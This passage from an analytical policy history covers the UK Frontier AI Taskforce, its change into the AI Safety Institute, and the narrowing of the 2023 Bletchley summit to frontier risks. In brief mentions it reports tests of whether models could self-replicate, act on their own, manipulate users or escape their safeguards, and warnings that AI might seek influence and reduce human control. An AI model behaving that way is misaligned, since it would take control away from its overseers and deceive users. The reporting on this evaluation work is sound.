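Several of the six partner organisations had money from donors worried about catastrophe, but the six covered a wider range than the board did. ARC Evals had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Redwood Research and RAND, an American research organisation, would help assess similar risks. Trail of Bits would study cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety would help the Taskforce work with other scientists. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to design tests of AI's effects on society, which was the closest the first partnerships came to the ordinary harms in the white paper.

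Hogarth was less clear about what the team would test. He wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access", which was more than Sunak's "early or priority access". But he would not tell TIME what kind of access, if any, the government had secured.

### National security comes first

On 12 September, five days after the progress report, Hogarth told the Lords that the Taskforce's core objective was "state capacity", meaning the government's ability to understand the technology and act on it. He argued that Parliament had been able to regulate fertility treatment sensibly in the 1980s because universities and the public sector had the experts. In AI, he said, the best researchers had moved to companies, which were now assessing their own products. He credited OpenAI with an "earnest" effort to test GPT-4 but did not think the arrangement could last.

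He also told the committee that AI was underhyped. Developers had increased the computing power behind a single model about 100 million times in ten years, he said, and might increase it by up to another million times in the next ten. Investment in companies trying to build superintelligence had grown from $20 million to $20 billion over the past decade. He had raised these concerns in his essay, but he emphasised nearer-term risks to the committee. A model that is good at writing software might help criminals attack computer networks, and one that is good at biology might make it easier to create a dangerous pathogen. He cited the WannaCry attack on the health service, which had disrupted more than 80 hospital trusts and cost £90 million, as an example of what could go wrong.

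Hogarth had not necessarily changed his mind about God-like AI. The Taskforce could test existing models for cyber and biological risks, and GCHQ and other agencies already had experts in those risks. Dealing with them also sounded like a normal responsibility of government. A peer who dismissed superintelligence could still see why ministers should know whether a chatbot helps people hack hospital computers.

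Baroness Harding was not entirely satisfied, because the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She thought Hogarth was building a "single-discipline" team, when most discoveries happen where disciplines meet. Hogarth asked for patience and pointed to Stokes-Lampard, who could speak for doctors whose patients arrive having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. He also argued, correctly, that bringing AI researchers and security officials together mixed disciplines, though this was not the mixture Harding had in mind.

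Lawrence pointed out that the United States had put a similar taskforce in its defence department. He asked why the UK's work was not in the Ministry of Defence if the danger was one of security, but nobody answered him. He had also gathered ideas for the Taskforce on DSIT's behalf, and the ones he described, such as working with government call centres, belonged to the April plan.

When Harding asked whether the Taskforce had given up on opportunities, Hogarth denied it, calling the issue "a sequencing challenge." He said the government would first get to grips with the security risks and could then think about the opportunities, because "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing."

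### Did Hogarth cause the turn to safety?

The public record suggests that Hogarth carried out a decision Sunak had already made. The joint statement of 24 May had given the Taskforce a safety role, and by 12 June Sunak was presenting its whole budget as money for safety. In the progress report, Hogarth wrote of the "ambitious mission given to us by the Prime Minister", and he told the Lords that he was trying to deliver Sunak's mandate.

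A new chair has good reason to say this, and events may have happened in a different order in private. Hogarth must have been discussing the job before 12 June, perhaps for weeks, and someone with his opinions could have made safety a condition of accepting it, which Sunak's speech would then have reflected. There is no direct evidence of this, though, and by early June Sunak had another reason to make the change, because he had promised a summit on AI safety and needed a team that knew something about the subject.

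DSIT was also moving in this direction before Hogarth arrived. According to Hogarth's progress report, Donelan recruited Rajkumar in April, the month she announced the £100 million, and Rajkumar "materially influenced" Britain's investment in frontier safety. The April date supports the later of the two start dates reported for Rajkumar. His recruitment also suggests that Donelan meant the line about safety in her April announcement seriously, even if most of the text around it was about growth.

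Hogarth probably had more influence on how far the Taskforce's purpose changed than on whether it changed. Another chair with the same instructions might have hired a few safety researchers for the summit and kept the public service pilots going. Hogarth put nearly all the Taskforce's early effort into recruiting people who could test frontier models, and he did not mention the pilots in his progress report.

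Hogarth had asked in his essay for AI companies to slow down, but the Taskforce had no power to make them. Sunak drew on the expertise without adopting the proposed constraints, as he did with the proposals in the frontier regulation paper.

### From Taskforce to institute

On 26 October, less than five months after Hogarth took charge of the Taskforce, Sunak announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute. A week later, during the summit, Donelan (2023) told Stowell in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the Taskforce was moving to "a more permanent structure". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Donelan justified it much as Hogarth had justified the Taskforce, arguing that companies tested their models to no common standard, that only governments could run tests that touched on national security, and that governments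 could not make good policy on a technology they did not understand.

Parts of the letter seem to respond to Harding. Donelan wrote of "sociotechnical infrastructure" and listed techniques for finding bias in training data among the tools the institute might develop. She was writing to Harding's committee, so she may have chosen her examples to please it. Near the end, she returned to the argument from April and predicted that safer AI would lead to wider adoption.

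She also said that the institute was "not a regulator itself" and would not decide how the government regulated AI. By January 2025, according to TIME, it had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart and was testing whether models could act on their own, manipulate users or escape their safeguards. But it could not certify that a model was safe, because the science of testing was too weak to rule out dangers. In January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, a peer asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligent AI, and a minister replied in part that the institute helps the government assess and identify risks.

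Hogarth remained chair when the Taskforce became the institute and when Labour renamed it, and DSIT's register lists his term as ending in December 2025. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) presented the new name as a retreat from safety, but Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that Peter Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change". The word "security" in the new name was close to how Hogarth had described the work to the Lords in 2023.

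Others took up most of the opportunities he had left for later. When the government renamed the institute, it also signed a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services. This was roughly the April 2023 plan without the aim of sovereignty. Labour has since created a fund for sovereign AI, which Elliott discussed with Sunak, and another AI Taskforce, which reports to the Prime Minister and is chaired by Lord Vallance. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the new Taskforce's job is to transform public services and unlock growth.

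## Why the summit was limited to frontier risks

Hogarth told the House of Lords that the government would deal with AI's security risks first and think about its opportunities later. Ministers set priorities for the summit in much the same way. In June 2023 they had promised to discuss "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", which could have covered almost any AI risk. By late September they had limited the main agenda to two dangers from the most advanced models and left bias, disinformation and job losses to other forums.

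### How the scope narrowed

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit. Four were about understanding and managing the risks, and the fifth was to show that safe AI could do good around the world. The only example of a risk was that AI might spread information that "could undermine biosecurity".

Three weeks later, the government's introduction to the summit named two categories of risk. The first was misuse, in which someone might use new AI abilities to carry out a biological or cyber attack or interfere with critical systems. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep "aligned with our values and intentions".

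The same document defined AI safety as preventing harm of any kind, whether to one person or to the whole world. Officials did not deny that bias, misinformation and mass automation were harmful, but they argued that international bodies already working on these problems, and each country's own policies, could deal with them best, and that the summit should not duplicate that work. Britain's own policy was the white paper's plan to rely on existing regulators.

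Critics also disliked the word "frontier". An industry body launched by four AI companies in July defined frontier models as ones that "exceed" the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society. He called "frontier" "an undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. This was a good objection to the companies' definition, since no existing model could exceed the best existing ones. The British definition included GPT-4 because it covered models that "match or exceed" today's best.

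A week before the summit, the government published three papers on the risks. According to its announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, one of them drew on intelligence assessments and concluded that generative AI would make attackers more capable. The main paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, left out powerful but specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This was narrower than the September scope, which had allowed for a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. But the government noted in its summary that the paper also covered social harms alongside misuse and loss of control, and that it did not represent government policy.

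The Government Office for Science produced the third paper, working with more than 50 experts from April to September, according to the UK government. So government scientists were studying the future of AI before Sunak met the company heads in May, although they may not have started with catastrophic risk in mind. According to City A.M.'s *No10*, they concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but that such a threat was "highly unlikely".

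Britain put the same two risks at the centre of the statement it wanted other countries to sign. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft of 16 October that singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology and warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". In the final text, the Bletchley Declaration, governments kept "catastrophic", dropped the warning about systems seeking influence, and added disinformation to the list of particular concerns.

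The agenda grew a little before the summit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four subjects that delegates discussed: misuse, unexpected leaps in ability, loss of control, and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. The last included bias, which the government had said in September was best left to others. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute welcomed the change but thought it had come late in the process. If so, the change probably came between the September document and the programme, which the AI Safety Summit's website (2023) dates to 16 October.

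### Clifford's evidence to MPs

Matt Clifford explained the choice of subject on 8 November, six days after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He expected the models of 2024 to have received 10 to 100 times as much investment as GPT-4. More investment generally produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a particular model would be able to do. Companies would make these models available to a very broad range of people "by default". If one was good at planning a biological attack, the public might have it before anyone knew about this ability. Clifford called 2023 "the calm before the storm" and argued that governments needed to prepare before the next models came out.

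Clifford also explained why governments could not leave the testing to the companies. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which he considered responsible. But at the time it had no serious competitor selling a similar chatbot. With its next model, it might lose customers to competitors during each month of testing. Companies also "do not have the knowledge of the most extreme cyber, bio and other threats", because much of that knowledge is secret.

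The spending figure was a technology investor's forecast, so it was less certain than it sounded, but the argument did not depend much on it. If the next models had cost only three times as much, their abilities would still have been hard to predict and the companies still in a hurry.

Clifford's argument explains why the government wanted to talk about frontier models better than it explains why other harms were left aside. A biased model is also easier to fix before release than afterwards, and he told the MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk. The frontier risks differed in that the government thought it had no one to deal with them. Emran Mian, the DSIT official who gave evidence beside him, said that data protection, medicines and competition already had regulators, and that "the gap has been on the safety side".

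### The national-security explanation

Much of this reasoning would have made sense to officials who cared little about Sunak's legacy, Britain's role after Brexit or the writings of effective altruists. The intelligence agencies already worked to prevent biological and cyber attacks. If preventing such attacks was the main reason for the summit's scope, the government did not need to adopt a new philosophy, because AI had become relevant to a problem it was already working on.

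Quite a lot of evidence supports this. Biosecurity was the first risk the government mentioned in its plans, security officials sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and one of the October papers drew on intelligence. According to a news report carried by AIPressRoom, Joe White, the technology envoy, said the agencies were working with the Taskforce on scenarios such as what might happen if criminals combined a language model with secret government documents.

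The timing counts against the security explanation. The agencies' documented work with the Taskforce came after June, when Sunak announced the summit. Published accounts of that spring describe company heads, advisers and scientists warning ministers about AI, but no intelligence chiefs. AI companies were also making the security argument. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the US Senate that within two or three years a language model might be able to suggest how to carry out a large biological attack. Ministers may therefore have got even the security part of the agenda partly from Anthropic.

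It also explains only half of the scope. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He divided the participants into three camps:

- Doomers, as their critics call them, feared that AI could cause human extinction. Stuart Russell made their case most powerfully, arguing that people were deliberately building something cleverer than themselves.
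- Optimists thought the technology very good and its dangers manageable. Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and Nick Clegg to put this view.
- Securo-pragmatists, among whom Martin counted himself, saw a series of separate problems, some already here and others on the way, which people could manage if they thought about them properly.

The September scope split the agenda evenly between misuse, a concern of securo-pragmatists, and loss of control, a concern of doomers. Martin thought biological weapons and large cyberattacks were credible dangers, but he described extinction as a threat that "to many looks implausible". If people with his background had written the agenda alone, they would probably have left loss of control out or made it a minor item. The push to give it equal weight must have come from others, and Sunak, the company heads and the safety community had all been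 talking about it.

Martin also worried about how governments would divide their limited effort. He recalled that ten or twenty years earlier, governments had warned of a "Cyber 9/11" and, in trying to prevent it, neglected the ordinary software flaws that let thieves steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that hype about extinction could have the same effect. This is a serious objection. Martin had worked on the earlier problem, and he supported the summit, calling it "a very good idea".

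### The invitation to China

A summit about terrorists and loss of control over AI was also easier for rival governments to attend. As CSIS pointed out, every country at Bletchley belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, so they had already agreed that nobody should make such weapons. Cybersecurity was more difficult, because discussions of AI and hacking in Washington are often about China. The delegates seem to have discussed only attacks by non-state groups, which avoided an argument between the US and China. Military AI was just as awkward. In August 2023 Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, predicted in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* that it would be "off the agenda" if China came.

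The government chose which security risks the summit would cover partly for diplomatic reasons. Hostile states were at least as dangerous as terrorists, and the agenda would have included them if it had been based only on the threat to Britain. The narrow agenda also avoided a dispute with the EU, whose officials wanted any agreement to fit the AI Act. Clifford told MPs that Britain and the EU regulated AI differently but were in "tight alignment" on safety.

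Britain did not at first plan to invite China. According to the Financial Times, the government originally described the summit as one for "like-minded countries". Some allies apparently had doubts over the summer about inviting China. Global Times' *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023) reported a disagreement with Japan, though the newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which had reason to welcome a split in the G7. In Britain, meanwhile, Garfinkel and Heim argued in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, written for GovAI, that the summit might be a "fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance.

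James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, confirmed China's invitation in September. He said "we cannot keep the UK public safe" from AI's risks while excluding one of the leading AI countries. The timing was bad because MPs were arguing about alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. The former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith wanted China kept out because it was not part of the "free world", according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" how China would take part.

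The week before the summit, Liz Truss wrote to Sunak asking him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that China had used technology to oppress millions of people and that "no reasonable person" expected it to keep its promises (HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*). Sunak replied in his Royal Society speech that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage the world's leading AI powers (Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023)). The same day, Dowden said China had accepted, but that he would "wait and see" whether its officials came (LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023)).

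Truss had reason to doubt China's promises, but the summit asked for very few. Other countries did not need to trust China for it to sign a statement that AI could be dangerous. Martin added that excluding China would not slow its development of AI, and that rules that left China out would not be global.

The government did not want China at every meeting. On the second day, Sunak chaired a meeting on model testing for companies and "like-minded" countries only, while Donelan chaired a parallel one for ministers that China attended. Some journalists took this to mean that China had refused to sign the testing agreement. Clifford told MPs that there had been no disagreement and that Britain had never planned to include China, because Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West and Western ones had none in China. He also said that such "quite intrusive" testing required shared values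 and long-standing security cooperation between countries, which seems the more important reason.

### The objections

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". Three British organisations coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over AI. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and union federations representing tens of millions of workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that they complained of a "closed door event" about speculative risks from systems built by the same companies that now wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that many people were already experiencing harm, such as "being fired from your job by algorithm" or failing to get a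 fair loan because of their postcode.

The signatories objected to both the summit's subject and its guest list. Organisers could have invited more unions and campaigners to discuss biological weapons, but that would have done little to satisfy people who wanted to discuss workers being sacked.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had been asking for a wider agenda since the summer. In September, *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023) set out how the institute thought the summit could succeed, and mentioned bias among the risks. The institute was invited, and on the first day it joined other guests in criticising their hosts. Their *Post-Summit civil society communique* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) called for laws requiring independent tests, legal liability when things went wrong, and regulators with power to punish. It argued that a decade of evidence about existing harms was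 enough to act on.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also signed the communique. It had taken the frontier regulation paper to No 10 that summer, but by November it was asking governments to cover "the full range of risks". This is some evidence that the safety community did not impose the narrow agenda. The centre may have wanted the government to do more about both frontier risks and other harms, which would be consistent with its other work.

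Kamala Harris made the same criticism more diplomatically, although the US, Britain's most important ally, supported the summit. In her speech at the US embassy on 1 November, she described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that she wanted the world to deal with "the full spectrum" of AI risks.

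Mian, one of the organisers, replied that people had "massively oversold" the contrast between civil society groups worried about the present and technical experts worried about extinction. Clifford, another organiser, described a demonstration at the summit in which government researchers showed a model giving less ambitious advice when it had clues that the person asking was working class. He also denied that the summit amounted to regulatory capture. He said that a company building something unusually powerful should face "unusual scrutiny", and that the small businesses using its models should not have to repeat the tests.

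Their weakest defence of the summit's narrow scope was that other parts of government were dealing with everyday harms. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the committee, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and Mian did not know. Mian said that the government had no plans for an AI bill because it had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers, but Clark's questions suggested that DSIT had not finished checking. Clark also pointed out that public bodies had published only six reports under a voluntary standard for disclosing their use of algorithms, more than a year after it began.

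The criticism became more convincing after the government closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported in September that ministers had dismissed the board's eight members without a public announcement. The board had studied public bodies' existing uses of AI, such as predicting welfare fraud. Neil Lawrence, its interim chair, said nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand and that he had "strong suspicions" about it. A DSIT spokesperson said the members' fixed terms had ended and the department would consult a wider pool of experts. When Mian gave MPs a similar explanation, Clark replied that it was normal to replace people when their terms ended.

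The new interest in frontier AI may not have caused the board's closure, though the timing looked bad. A former senior official told The Record that ministers had lost interest in the centre's work well before then, as it served under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. The board was probably easy to close because it had already lost its supporters in government.

### What the government wanted from Bletchley

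The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. They agreed on a rough definition of frontier AI, and that it could be dangerous and they should study the dangers together. The declaration also covers human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, as *After the Summit* (2023) notes. China signed this too, so countries could clearly agree on a broader statement as long as it was vague. But in its closing summary, the UK government still described misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in ability as "particularly pressing".

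Clifford said the Declaration created no formal obligations, and that in the summer his team would have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda. Governments went further and agreed to nominate experts for a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which Clifford hoped would be ready just before the next generation of models.

The testing agreement was closer to what Britain had wanted since June. Nine developers said they would work with governments to test new models for the most serious risks before release. Seven of them had already made voluntary promises to the White House, and Britain added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company. The UK government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes* (2023) says governments planned to share results where they could do so safely and to develop common standards. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not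 explain how this differed from the access three of the companies had promised in June. The main difference seems to have been that more companies and governments took part.

Clifford told MPs that he believed the companies had signed the agreement in good faith, but that they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also said that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two meetings on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits. France later chose a broader theme.
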